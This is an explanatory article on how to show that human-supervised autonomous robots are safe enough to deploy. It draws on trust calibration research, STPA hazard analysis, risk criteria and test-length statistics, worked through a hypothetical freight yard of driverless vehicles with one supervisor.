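# Trusted autonomy for robots under human supervision: what must be shown before deployment

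## What human-on-the-loop robots are and why their usefulness depends on trust

A human-on-the-loop robot carries out its task by itself while a person supervises it and can stop or override it. The loop is the cycle in which a robot senses its surroundings, chooses an action and acts. A supervisor on the loop watches that cycle from outside and steps in when something goes wrong. A human-in-the-loop robot, by contrast, works for a while, then stops until someone gives it a command.

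The on-the-loop arrangement is appealing because one person can oversee several robots at once, but this works only if that person can look away from each of them. A supervisor without good grounds for relying on a robot will keep watching it, and a robot that needs constant watching saves very little labour. Autonomy is trusted when someone has shown its trustworthiness well enough to justify a supervisor in relying on it.

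In a hypothetical freight yard, ten driverless vehicles move trailers between the gate, the parking rows and the loading docks, while people on foot cross the same ground to couple and uncouple the trailers. One supervisor in a control room oversees all ten on screens and can stop any of them. Before the first working shift, the owner needs evidence that this arrangement is safe enough.

### In the loop and on the loop

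*Trusted Autonomy Between Humans and Robots* (Nahavandi, 2017) gives the Patriot, an American missile battery that shoots down aircraft and missiles, as an example of in-the-loop control. The battery selects a target by rules that people have set, but fires only after an operator confirms.

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that defends ships against missiles that have got past the fleet's other defences. The U.S. Navy first installed it in 1980. According to the Navy's fact file *MK 15* (2021), the gun searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets by itself, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. Nobody approves individual shots, but the supervisor has an abort button.

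A supervisor may press the button too late to prevent a mistake. According to the Navy, the Phalanx fires 4,500 rounds a minute against missiles and aircraft, or 75 a second. If a supervisor takes two seconds to recognise a mistake and press the button, the gun will have fired 150 rounds. In *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Scharre and Horowitz (2015) acknowledge that supervisors of defensive weapons in general may be too late to prevent the first wrong engagement, though they can still prevent the next. At least 30 countries use or are developing such human-supervised systems, because an incoming missile leaves no time for a person to approve each shot. Scharre and Horowitz add that the crew shares a ship or a base with the weapon and can disable it by hand if the software fails. The freight yard supervisor sits in a control room and has no such last resort within reach.

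Whether a machine counts as in or on the loop depends on how its operators run it. Nahavandi took his definitions from Scharre and Horowitz, yet they list the Patriot among the on-the-loop weapons. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the manufacturer, Raytheon, describes "automated operations" with a human override. Most likely, each description fits a different mode of the same battery. Civilian machines also switch modes. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a ground vehicle that drives itself on clear roads, pulls over when it detects a construction crew, and signals a control room so that a remote operator can take it through. The vehicle goes from driving on its own to having a human in the loop, so testers have to examine the switch as well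 as the two modes.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" mark a difference that matters a great deal for safety. If the person does nothing, an in-the-loop robot stays halted, whereas an on-the-loop robot carries on. Some writers would still drop the terms. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that the idea of a loop suited simpler, linear systems but is no longer useful for complex ones, and that finding a place for a person in or on the loop offers a kind of comfort about accountability. The criticism is partly fair, because "on the loop" describes a supervisor who has a way to intervene but leaves open whether that person can see trouble coming in time to use it.

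### Nahavandi's framework

Saeid Nahavandi of Deakin University in Australia wrote his 2017 article as robots with a human on the loop were replacing those with a human in the loop. He called trusted autonomy the "greatest technical barrier" facing on-the-loop robots and traced it to three factors.

The first factor in trust is the human supervisor. People differ in how readily they rely on a machine, depending on their experience, culture, age and profession, so two supervisors can watch the same vehicle and trust it to different degrees. The second factor is the robot, whose competence testers can measure by giving it known inputs and checking for the expected results. The third is the environment. Bad weather degrades sensors, and a vehicle that navigates by satellite can head in the wrong direction if someone sends it counterfeit signals. Supervisors may respond by restricting the robot,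 for instance by capping its speed. Nahavandi allows them to relax such limits as their confidence grows, but only in line with the robot's *verified* trustworthiness, which a few weeks without incident would not establish on their own.

Nahavandi also names three groups of quantities to measure, in both predictable and uncertain surroundings:

- **Performance**, which covers competence, accuracy, reliability and robustness. In the yard, this includes how often a vehicle fails to detect a person on foot.
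- **Transparency** of the part of the robot that makes decisions. The supervisor should be able to tell why a vehicle has slowed down, and whether it has noticed the person ahead.
- **Security vulnerabilities**, such as a way for an outsider to take control of a vehicle or falsify its position.

The article calls for comprehensive efforts to "demonstrate, test, and de-risk" these technologies but leaves the method to subject-matter experts and does not state how much evidence would be enough. It comes closest when discussing armed robots, where it says that even 99% accuracy would not excuse one accidental death, so fully autonomous robots should stay away from civilians until their detection and decisions are "absolutely trustworthy". The worry is reasonable, since a vehicle that judges 99% of its encounters with pedestrians correctly gets one in a hundred wrong. But a buyer cannot use this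 standard, because no finite set of tests can show that a robot never fails. Somebody has to set a tolerable failure rate and work out what evidence would support it.

The article assigns certification to "a regulator" without naming one or describing the standard it would apply. In the meantime, Nahavandi wants new robots to work with restricted functions and under human supervision wherever people could be harmed. This is sensible advice, but it assumes that the supervisor is already an effective safeguard, and the supervisor's performance needs evidence as much as the robot's does.

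Eight years later, a Department of Defense guidebook offered far more on method, with sections on simulation, adversarial testing and measuring human-machine teams. It still listed test adequacy and coverage among the challenges, and it described the available models and measures of human-machine teaming as neither comprehensive nor mature. The guidebook is mainly for independent government test teams, which a freight company does not have.

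### Trust, trustworthiness and calibration

Trust is a person's attitude toward a robot, while trustworthiness is how well the robot actually performs and how safely it fails, whatever anyone believes about it. The Department of Defense makes the same distinction, noting that trust varies from person to person and that testers can measure trustworthiness more objectively. Its guidebook puts effective performance first among the components of trustworthiness. The others include safety, security, reliability, the ability to report problems the system cannot handle, and people's ability to control the system when things go wrong.

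Nahavandi confuses a person's trust in a robot with the robot's ability. He first defines trust as a person's level of confidence in an autonomous system, and shortly afterwards as the system's own ability to perform a task under uncertain conditions. He cites Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) for the second definition, but that paper defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Nahavandi also writes that giving the supervisor essential information and making the robot a team player "inevitably increase trust". But accurate information about a poor robot ought to *reduce* trust, and a developer who tries to raise trust in such a robot will be solving the wrong problem.

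Lee and See also separate trust from reliance. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, which is an attitude. That attitude shapes an intention to rely on the machine, and the intention leads to reliance only if circumstances permit. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to engage it. Workload and self-confidence also affect what people do. So asking supervisors to rate their trust in the vehicles cannot replace observing how often they check the screens.

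A supervisor needs calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches the robot's trustworthiness and so leads the supervisor to rely on the robot neither too much nor too little. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They add two requirements, resolution and specificity. *Resolution* is how closely trust follows differences in capability. It is poor if, for example, heavy rain halves the distance at which the vehicles detect a person and the supervisor becomes only slightly more watchful. *Specificity* is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A vehicle may be excellent at reversing a trailer into a dock and much weaker at noticing somebody who steps out from between two parked trailers, and a single overall impression of the vehicle hides the difference.

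Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the machine does), process (how it does it) and purpose (what its designers meant it for). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. A supervisor who has watched the vehicles run smoothly for six months knows about their performance, but may not know that the designers never meant them to work in fog.

A supervisor who is inclined to trust automation may be safer than a suspicious one. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others detected 18.7%. This is one laboratory result, and Lee and See call it unexpected. They suggest that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but leave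 the idea for further research.

### Why both errors make the robot useless

The cost of distrust can be put in numbers. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, proposed a simple equation for the number of robots that one person can control:

fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time

Activity time is how long a robot keeps working effectively after a command. Interaction time is how much of the person's attention the robot takes up, including the time spent monitoring it and recalling what it was doing. Suppose each vehicle in the yard works for ten minutes between commands and needs one minute of attention in that time. Fan-out is 10 ÷ 1 = 10, so one supervisor can just handle all ten vehicles. If the supervisor distrusts the vehicles and watches each for another four minutes, fan-out drops to 10 ÷ 5 = 2, and the yard needs five supervisors. If the supervisor watches a vehicle for the whole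 ten minutes, fan-out is 1, and the yard needs as many supervisors as it would drivers.

Even these figures are probably too optimistic for the yard, because Olsen and Wood expect interaction time to rise with the number of robots. They first tried to predict how long people would leave a simulated robot alone by timing how long it could run unattended, and their predictions were much too high. Videotapes showed users redirecting robots before they reached a dead end, and setting them short goals because they did not trust the robots to sort out small problems. A buyer therefore cannot use a developer's figure for unattended running time to estimate how much labour the robots will save.

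Distrust can also be unsafe. Kraus and colleagues (2019) point out in *The more you know* that drivers who distrust an automated car may keep control of it when the automation would have driven more safely.

Overtrust is harder to notice because it makes the yard appear more productive. A supervisor who stops checking the screens spends less time on each vehicle, so fan-out rises. The problem shows up at the first hazardous failure, an error that will cause harm unless something or someone intervenes. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when its automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

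During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries misclassified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as missiles and shot both down, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the operating protocol had been "largely automatic", MIT Technology Review reported. Michael Vane, the general who asked for an Army review of the incidents, was worried about a "lack of vigilance" among the crews and an "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Overtrust was only part of the problem, since the system had misidentified the aircraft. But supervisors are there to catch such errors, and trained crews with the power to override the system did not prevent either shootdown.

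### From trust to evidence

A supervisor's impression of a robot can be too favourable or too unfavourable, so the case for relying on the robot has to rest on tests. Verification checks that the robot meets its specification. Validation checks that it does what is needed in real use, which in the Department of Defense's glossary means the most realistic environment achievable. Suppose the yard's specification requires a vehicle to stop for an adult standing 20 metres ahead in dry daylight. A vehicle that does so every time passes verification. If it then fails to stop for a worker crouching beside a trailer at dusk, it fails validation, and the specification is at fault because it omitted a situation that occurs in the yard every evening.

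Derisking means finding and removing the main ways a system could fail, in cheap and safe settings, before people are exposed to it. Nahavandi's example is the driving simulator, which lets researchers study both a vehicle design and how the person supervising it behaves before any real test drive. In the yard, the crouching worker should appear first in simulation, then as a dummy on a closed track, and only after that as a real person.

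For a developer, buyer or assessor, the work falls into eight tasks, in this order:

1. State the claim: the robot's task, its setting, the supervisor's role and the acceptable risk.
2. Work out how much testing that claim needs.
3. Test whether the supervisor can do the job.
4. Test the stop control, the communication link and the automatic fallback.
5. Test the whole arrangement in realistic conditions, from simulation to field trials.
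6. Assemble the results into a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and probe it for weak points.
7. Choose who assesses the evidence, and whether to seek formal certification.
8. Decide whether to deploy, and settle in advance what would reopen the decision.

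## Stating the claim: the task, the setting, the supervisor's role and the acceptable risk

Testers can check a claim only if it is clear in advance which results would refute it. "The vehicles are trustworthy" is still too vague for that. If a vehicle narrowly missed a worker at dusk, its developer could reply that the claim didn't cover driving at dusk.

*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study for the US Department of Defense, says that testers of any system must identify its tasks, measurable outcomes for those tasks, the conditions likely to affect the outcomes, and test points that allow inferences across those conditions. The claim must state the tasks, outcomes and conditions before anyone can choose the test points. For a robot with a human on the loop, it must also state what the supervisor does, because some of the outcomes depend on that person.

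### How requirements go wrong

The Department of Defense guidebook describes engineers trying to write a seemingly simple requirement, that a robot arm should avoid objects in its workspace while grasping a tool. Some teams write too much, requiring both that "the arm shall not contact objects" and that "the arm shall grasp the tool". The arm cannot obey both, because a tool is an object. If they list the objects to avoid instead, the list will omit objects they didn't anticipate. Other teams delete every statement about the arm's behaviour as untestable or too vague, and keep only a top-level requirement that gives the designer almost no guidance.

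The yard's owner could write a requirement that is too broad or too narrow. "Vehicles shall operate safely around people" is too broad to test. The rule about stopping for an adult 20 metres ahead is easy to test but too narrow, since it doesn't cover the crouching worker. The Department of Defense recommends stating what the system must achieve rather than how, setting the minimum capability needed, using measurable goals and writing down the assumed operating constraints. Writing down the constraints takes some effort, because people leave a lot unsaid when they write instructions for other people. For example, a human driver doesn't need to be told not to squeeze between a worker and the trailer he is coupling.

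A requirement can be precise without covering the supervisor's role. For example, a vehicle could meet the requirement that it "shall begin braking within half a second of receiving a stop command" with nobody at the control desk. The Department of Defense wants testable requirements for who has authority, who is responsible and how control passes between person and machine. For on-the-loop systems, it wants testers to check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts the person, and whether the person responds effectively.

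The claim also needs to specify a minimum amount of work, such as a number of trailer moves per shift, because a vehicle that stays parked would otherwise meet it.

### The operational design domain

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the robot is supposed to work. For autonomous vehicles on public roads, the definition in the California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 rules (*Order to Adopt*) covers the environment, the time of day, and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent.

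Berger (2024), in *STPA Guide*, a report for the Finnish research centre VTT, gives a worked example similar to the freight yard, in which a driverless machine carries goods around an industrial area that it shares with workers and human-driven vehicles. Berger describes the machine's speed, mass, blind spots, sensor range and stopping distance, along with the weather, the traffic rules and the network connection. The safety sensors detect a person at 4 metres at most, but the machine needs about 15 metres to stop from its top speed of 30 km/h on dry asphalt. Berger assumes that the machine can stop within the distance it observes. At full speed, this depends on its other sensors, and an assessor should ask for evidence that they are good enough.

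People on Berger's site carry electronic tags that help machines detect them, but Berger warns that nobody can be sure everyone has one. The domain therefore has to include people without tags. Berger's machine works outdoors in Nordic conditions, but the analysis leaves out the weather and assumes daylight. That is reasonable in a tutorial, but a real claim with the same assumptions would be unsupported for most of a Finnish winter.

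For the freight yard, the owner writes:

- Place: the fenced yard, including the gate, the parking rows and the loading docks.
- Speed: at most 5 metres per second, or 18 km/h.
- Light and weather: daylight or floodlights, dry ground or moderate rain, visibility of at least 100 metres, no snow or ice.
- People: workers on foot anywhere in the yard, including people who crouch beside trailers or step out from between them.
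- Traffic: ten driverless vehicles, plus lorries with human drivers.

"Visibility of at least 100 metres" is better than "no fog", because two people can disagree about whether a grey morning counts as fog. Every exclusion also has to be enforced. If the claim excludes ice, a person or a sensor has to detect it and trigger the vehicles' fallback to a minimal risk condition, which California defines as a stable, stopped condition. A narrow domain makes the claim easier to support, but the yard then needs human drivers for more hours.

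### The supervisor's role

"A person supervises the vehicles" could describe three quite different jobs.

In the first, the supervisor watches the robots and can veto what they do. Nobody prompts the supervisor, so safety depends on that person noticing the danger. The closest equivalent in California is the test driver, who sits in the vehicle, ready to take over at once. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that test drivers must monitor the vehicle's surroundings, how its steering and brakes respond, and how the automated system reacts to those surroundings. A supervisor in a control room has to monitor the same things on screens for ten vehicles.

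A supervisor may instead respond only when a robot requests help. California uses the term *remote assistant* for a person who gives a vehicle information or advice in situations it cannot manage, and who can set it new goals but does not drive it. This arrangement fails when the robot does not detect that it needs help, for example because it has not detected a worker.

The third job is remote driving. California defines a *remote driver* as someone who performs some or all of the driving in real time, including steering and braking. The driver therefore needs a clear picture and a fast connection.

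The California DMV took its definitions of remote assistant and remote driver from a standard of SAE International, an engineering association, after companies objected that its draft did not match industry practice. A buyer can use these definitions as a model because developers already know them, but neither quite fits a supervisor with a stop button. A remote assistant may alert the automated system that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition, while real-time braking is a remote driver's task. So a button that sends a stop request to the driving software seems to count as assistance, and one that applies the brakes directly seems to count as driving. The difference also matters for safety, because software that has already failed may not act on the request.

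Berger assigns the jobs of supervisor and remote operator to separate people. The supervisor oversees the system and gives the machines their missions, and the remote operator steers individual machines by camera when necessary. The freight yard's supervisor has only the first job. This person assigns moves, watches all ten vehicles and can stop any of them with that vehicle's own stop control, which acts directly on the brakes, but cannot steer them.

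A supervisor can have more than one job, but the claim should then include their order of priority, because a supervisor who spends three minutes helping one of ten vehicles around a badly parked trailer is not watching the other nine.

### Listing the hazards

Once the setting and the roles are fixed, the owner can list the ways someone could get hurt. One method for doing this, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. It grew out of work by Nancy Leveson at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wanted to include accidents in which no part breaks. Berger gives an example that an analysis looking only for broken components would miss. A vehicle drives at 30 km/h on an isolated site, a speed its designers considered safe, but bad weather makes the road slippery, the braking distance grows and the vehicle crashes.

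Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, set out four steps.

The first step is to define the losses, hazards and constraints. A loss is something the people involved cannot accept, such as an injury. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in the worst conditions. It must be a state the system should never enter, so "aircraft in flight" does not qualify. For the freight yard, a better hazard than Berger's first one is that a moving vehicle comes closer to a person in its path than a stated minimum distance. Berger's, that the machine moves when people are nearby, would not work there because people are nearby all day.

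Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that vehicles must keep that distance. Leveson and Thomas also recommend constraints for when the hazard occurs anyway. If a vehicle comes too close, something must detect this and prevent a collision. The yard has two safeguards for this, the protective stop and the supervisor.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. Commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The yard's supervisor is at the top, the driving software below, and the brakes and steering at the bottom. The protective stop acts on the brakes separately from the driving software. An arrow means only that the designers have provided a way to send a command; the analyst does not assume that anyone will send it or that the vehicle will obey. Even a rough diagram can reveal a gap, such as a supervisor who has a stop control for a vehicle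 but no camera view of the row where it is working.

The third step is to ask how each command could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas name four ways and apply them to people exactly as they do to machines. The supervisor therefore appears in the analysis as a controller who can act wrongly, late or not at all:

| How the command can be unsafe | Example for the supervisor's stop control | Requirement that follows |
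|---|---|---|
| Not given | The supervisor does not stop a vehicle that is heading for a worker | The supervisor must stop any vehicle that heads for a worker without slowing |
| Given in the wrong situation | The supervisor stops a vehicle in front of a moving lorry when nobody is in the vehicle's path | The supervisor must let a vehicle clear a lorry's path unless someone is in the vehicle's way |
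| Too early, too late or out of order | The supervisor presses stop when the vehicle is already too close to brake in time | The supervisor must press stop within a stated number of seconds of the danger becoming visible |
| Ended too soon or held too long | The supervisor releases the stop while a worker is still between the vehicle and a trailer | The supervisor must hold the stop until the worker is clear |

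Each example describes the actual state of the yard, and the next step covers the supervisor's beliefs. Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep an unsafe command on the list even when a safeguard exists, since the safeguard may fail. The developer therefore cannot leave out "the vehicle does not brake for a worker" because the supervisor would step in. The supervisor may be unable to meet a requirement just because it is written down, so the number of seconds in the third row has to come from measurements of real people.

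In the fourth step, analysts work out why someone would give an unsafe command and why a correct command might have no effect. The supervisor might fail to press stop because a camera image has frozen or because the last twenty alerts were false alarms. Or the supervisor might press stop in time, but the radio link might lose the command. Each scenario can become a design requirement or a test case.

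The Department of Defense describes a team that applied STPA to an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight test procedures. Some handoffs between the human and the autonomy were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre meant to return control safely to the human was possibly unsafe. The case is good evidence that the mandatory processes had missed a lot, but weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods, since any second review would probably have found some of the same problems.

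STPA has two main limitations, according to the Department of Defense. The quality of its results depends heavily on the analysts' skill, and it does not produce probabilities. The owner gets a list of what could go wrong but still has to decide how often it may happen.

### Choosing a risk criterion

The easiest rule to explain is that the vehicles must be no worse than a competent human driver. Engineers call similar rules "positive risk balance" and "globally at least as good". *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) argues that politicians and the public should be able to understand the results of a safety assessment, and they can understand a comparison with human drivers.

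It is hard to choose the right human drivers for comparison. Averages for human drivers include people who are tired or distracted, but no accident statistics cover competent, attentive drivers alone. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025), UN Regulation 157 and EU Regulation 2022/1426, two sets of rules for automated vehicles, both take human driving as the baseline, but only the EU text ties the criteria to the system's own operational design domain. The setting matters because accident rates for lorries on motorways are a poor guide to the risk of moving trailers among people on foot. Overall figures can also hide a change in who gets hurt. The yard's vehicles could hit more pedestrians than human drivers do and still have fewer collisions in total because they hit fewer lorries.

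Under the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable", the owner must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost too much for the benefit they bring. If a cheap fenced walkway would halve the risk to people on foot, the owner should build it even if the vehicles already do better than human drivers, whereas a comparison with humans alone would not require it. But the principle sets no numerical limit on risk, so a test cannot refute a claim that rests on it alone. It also lets the company that would have to pay for a measure judge whether it costs too much, and it could allow a high risk that is expensive to reduce.

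The third option is "absence of unreasonable risk", the notion of safety in both the UN and EU regulations. California uses similar wording when it defines a safety case. The phrase is broad enough to cover not only the average number of accidents but also other concerns, such as a risk that falls unfairly on one group of workers. One objection is that the phrase means nothing until somebody says which risks are unreasonable.

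*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes to settle this with acceptance criteria that reflect the expectations of the people with a stake in the system. Global criteria cover the vehicle's whole operation, while others apply to particular scenarios. The yard needs both, because the overall rate of dangerous events could be low even if most of them happened to the people who couple trailers at dusk.

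The California DMV acknowledges that no single safety standard covers automated driving, so it asks manufacturers to explain which standards and methods they used. The yard's owner has to explain this too. The most sensible choice is to combine the rules by setting a numerical limit that a test can refute, using human performance in the same yard as the benchmark, and requiring any further improvement that is reasonably practicable. Someone then has to turn the limit into test targets with clear pass and fail conditions, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out, because an acceptance criterion does not specify how to test it.

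### The yard's target and how to share it out

The freight yard's target is at most one injury-capable event per 100,000 vehicle-hours. An injury-capable event is a hazardous failure that neither the protective stop nor the supervisor catches, whether or not it injures anyone. Counting only injuries would omit failures where a worker happened to jump clear, and so make the vehicles look safer than they are.

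The yard's target figure is invented. A real owner would start from injury and near-miss records for human drivers in the same or similar yards. The target is also cruder than the method in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, and it gives a bruised leg the same weight as a death. That method multiplies the probability of a crash by its severity and by how often the scenario arises, then adds the results across the whole domain.

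If each vehicle works 5,000 hours a year, the fleet accumulates 50,000 vehicle-hours, and the target allows an average of one injury-capable event every two years. Some owners and some of the people who work there would find that too many. They should debate it before testing starts, because nobody will have a result to defend yet.

The owner divides the target among the driving software, the protective stop and the supervisor:

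- The driving software may cause at most one hazardous failure per 1,000 vehicle-hours.
- The protective stop must catch 90% of those failures, which leaves one per 10,000 hours.
- The supervisor must catch 90% of the rest, which leaves one per 100,000 hours.

In one line, the calculation is:

1/1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1/100,000

The claim is that, in the stated domain, ten vehicles with one supervisor, who can stop each of them but cannot steer, will do the required number of trailer moves with at most one injury-capable event per 100,000 vehicle-hours. This is now specific enough for a test to refute. Each of the three shares is a smaller claim that testers can check separately, and the rates determine how many hours of testing are needed.

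The supervisor's task is demanding. With ten vehicles running, a failure gets past the protective stop about once every 1,000 hours of yard operation, or once in 125 eight-hour shifts, and the supervisor has to catch nine out of ten of these. Even the better group in Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman's laboratory experiment caught little more than half of the failures. The task was different, but the result gives no reason to take 90% for granted. If the yard's supervisor caught only half, the rate would rise to one event per 20,000 vehicle-hours, five times the target. To meet the target, the protective stop would then have to catch 98% of hazardous failures instead of 90%.

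The supervisor's 90% also applies only to failures that the protective stop misses, and these may be the hardest to see. A worker behind a trailer could be hidden from both the vehicle's sensors and the yard's cameras. Leveson and Thomas add that when two controllers act on the same process, one may make assumptions about what the other will do. A supervisor who has seen the protective stop work many times may wait for it to work again. A supervisor's score on ordinary failures could therefore greatly overstate their performance on the failures that the protective stop misses, so testers need to measure the 90% on those.

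## How much testing is enough

The amount of testing needed to support a safety claim depends on how easily an unsafe fleet could pass by luck. A fleet that has run for a month without a hazardous failure may be very safe, or it may be dangerous and have a failure next week.

### Counting hours

Suppose hazardous failures occur at a constant average rate, and one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of running for a time T without any failure is then:

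P(no failures) = e^(−rate × T)

A fleet that averages one failure per 1,000 vehicle-hours has a 37% chance of running 1,000 vehicle-hours without a failure, a 14% chance of running 2,000 and a 5% chance of running 3,000. So 1,000 vehicle-hours without a failure are weak evidence that the failure rate is below one per 1,000 vehicle-hours, while 3,000 are fairly strong evidence.

The chance of seeing no failures in time T is e^(−x), where x is the failure rate times T. This chance is 5% when x is about 3, so a failure-free time T supports a failure rate below about 3/T at 95% confidence. If one failure occurs, the calculation uses the chance of seeing at most one, which is e^(−x)(1 + x). This is 5% when x is about 4.7, so the bound rises to about 4.7/T.

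Here, "95% confidence" means that if the true rate were above the bound, a test this long would have gone this well at most 5% of the time. This differs from a 95% probability that the fleet is safe, which would also depend on what people had reason to believe before the test.

A US military test-planning guide by STAT T&E COE (2013) describes a weaker common rule that also uses the number three. Under this "three times rule", testers run a system for three times the required mean time between failures and allow one failure. This gives 80% confidence, meaning that a fleet with exactly the required mean time between failures would pass one time in five.

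All of this assumes that the failure rate is constant. A software update or the start of winter may change it. Ten vehicles that each run for 300 hours in the same dry fortnight also provide less than 3,000 hours of independent evidence.

### Counting trials

A protective stop acts only when a hazard appears, so testers count trials instead of hours. If the stop works with probability R, the chance of n successes in a row is R^n. For R = 90%, that chance falls below 5% at 29 trials, and for R = 99%, it does so at 299. So, at 95% confidence, 29 successes in a row support 90% reliability and 299 support 99% reliability.

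| Claim, at 95% confidence | Test with no failures | Test with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| At most one failure per 100,000 hours | 300,000 hours | 474,000 hours |
| At most one failure per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 4,740 hours |
| At least 90% of trials succeed | 29 trials | 46 trials |
| At least 99% of trials succeed | 299 trials | 473 trials |

Developers often report much smaller tests. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, calculates that 20 successes in 20 trials give a lower bound of only 83.2% on the success rate. It uses a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The one-sided method used here gives 86%, so a buyer comparing two developers should check that both used the same method.

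A good system can also fail these tests. A stop that works 95% of the time has only a 23% chance of passing the test that requires 29 successes in a row. A stop that works 99% of the time has a 75% chance of passing that test and a 92% chance of passing the longer one, which allows one failure in 46 trials. A developer who is confident in the stop but worried about a single unlucky failure should choose the longer test, and must do so before the first trial.

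### Testing the yard's target

The yard's target is at most one event capable of causing injury per 100,000 vehicle-hours. Proving directly that the vehicles meet it takes about 300,000 vehicle-hours without a failure. Ten vehicles running day and night would need 3.4 years to complete the test. At the yard's normal 50,000 vehicle-hours a year, it would take six years, and the developer would almost certainly replace the software before it ended.

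Splitting the claim among the driving software, the protective stop and the supervisor cuts the testing needed by a factor of about a hundred. The driving software needs 3,000 hours without a hazardous failure, which ten vehicles running non-stop could complete in less than two weeks. The protective stop and the supervisor need 29 successful trials each.

Testing three claims at 95% confidence each leaves at most a 5% chance of accepting a fleet that misses the overall target, because the owner accepts the fleet only if all three parts pass. If the fleet misses the target, at least one part must have missed its share, and that part had at most a 5% chance of passing. The main weakness of the split is the multiplication.

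### When both safeguards miss the same failure

The multiplication works only if the supervisor's 90% holds for the failures that the protective stop misses.

Suppose 10% of hazardous failures happen in fog that hides people from both the vehicles' sensors and the yard's cameras. The claim excludes visibility below 100 metres, but fog can come in before anyone halts the fleet. Even if both safeguards work perfectly in clear air, the event rate is 1/1,000 × 0.1 per hour, or one per 10,000 hours. That is ten times the target, and any mistakes in clear air would raise it further. Yet each safeguard alone catches 90% of all hazardous failures, and would pass all 29 of its trials if testers ran them only in clear weather.

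Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of one program written separately and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), give one reason, which is that some inputs are harder than others. When one version fails, that suggests the input is difficult, so a second version is also more likely to fail on it. Similarly, a worker crouching in a trailer's shadow is hard for a laser scanner, a camera and a tired supervisor to detect.

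The problem is worse when safeguards share software. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, ran 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed its work to another. When both agents were copies of the same model, both failed on 90% of the missions where either did. Using a different model for the second agent made their failures significantly less correlated, but choosing one from a different vendor made no significant further difference. These were software agents, so the 90% figure is of little use to a vehicle buyer, but a protective stop that uses the same person-detection model as the driving software will likewise tend to miss the same people.

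Butler and Finelli show why testing for independence, instead of assuming it, rarely works when failures are rare. Suppose two versions of a program each fail once per 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but suppose they really fail together once in 10 million hours. A hundred years of testing would probably turn up no joint failure, and the testers might take this as proof of independence. Butler and Finelli conclude that such experiments can refute independence but cannot establish it at such low failure rates.

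The yard has a similar problem. By the claim's figures, a failure gets past the protective stop once per 10,000 vehicle-hours. Waiting to see how the supervisor handles 29 of these failures would take 290,000 vehicle-hours, almost as long as the direct test. Testers therefore have to stage the failures, and the result depends on how closely they resemble real ones.

The owner can avoid the assumption by requiring more of one safeguard. If the protective stop alone catches 99% of hazardous failures, the rate is 1/1,000 × 0.01, which meets the target even if the supervisor catches nothing. Any failures the supervisor does catch add a margin of safety. Showing that the stop is this reliable takes 299 successful trials instead of 29. At 15 a day on a closed track, they would take four working weeks, which is a short time to spend removing the weakest step in the argument. The trials still have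 to include fog, dusk and crouching workers about as often as these occur in real failures.

### Why very low rates are out of reach

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered far stricter targets than the yard's. In their example, a system may have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which means an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Observing a single failure would take, on average, about 1.1 million years with one test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units running in parallel.

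Fixing the bugs that testing finds does not remove the need for impractically long tests. Bugs that cause frequent failures appear first, so later ones take longer to find, and fixing them improves the system less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from one program's repair record and estimated that it would need 23 fixes to reach the required reliability. Testers would wait an average of 340,000 years for the last of these bugs to appear. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in test data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the mean time to failure that the system had reached. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. A repair may also introduce a new fault, which only another long test can rule out.

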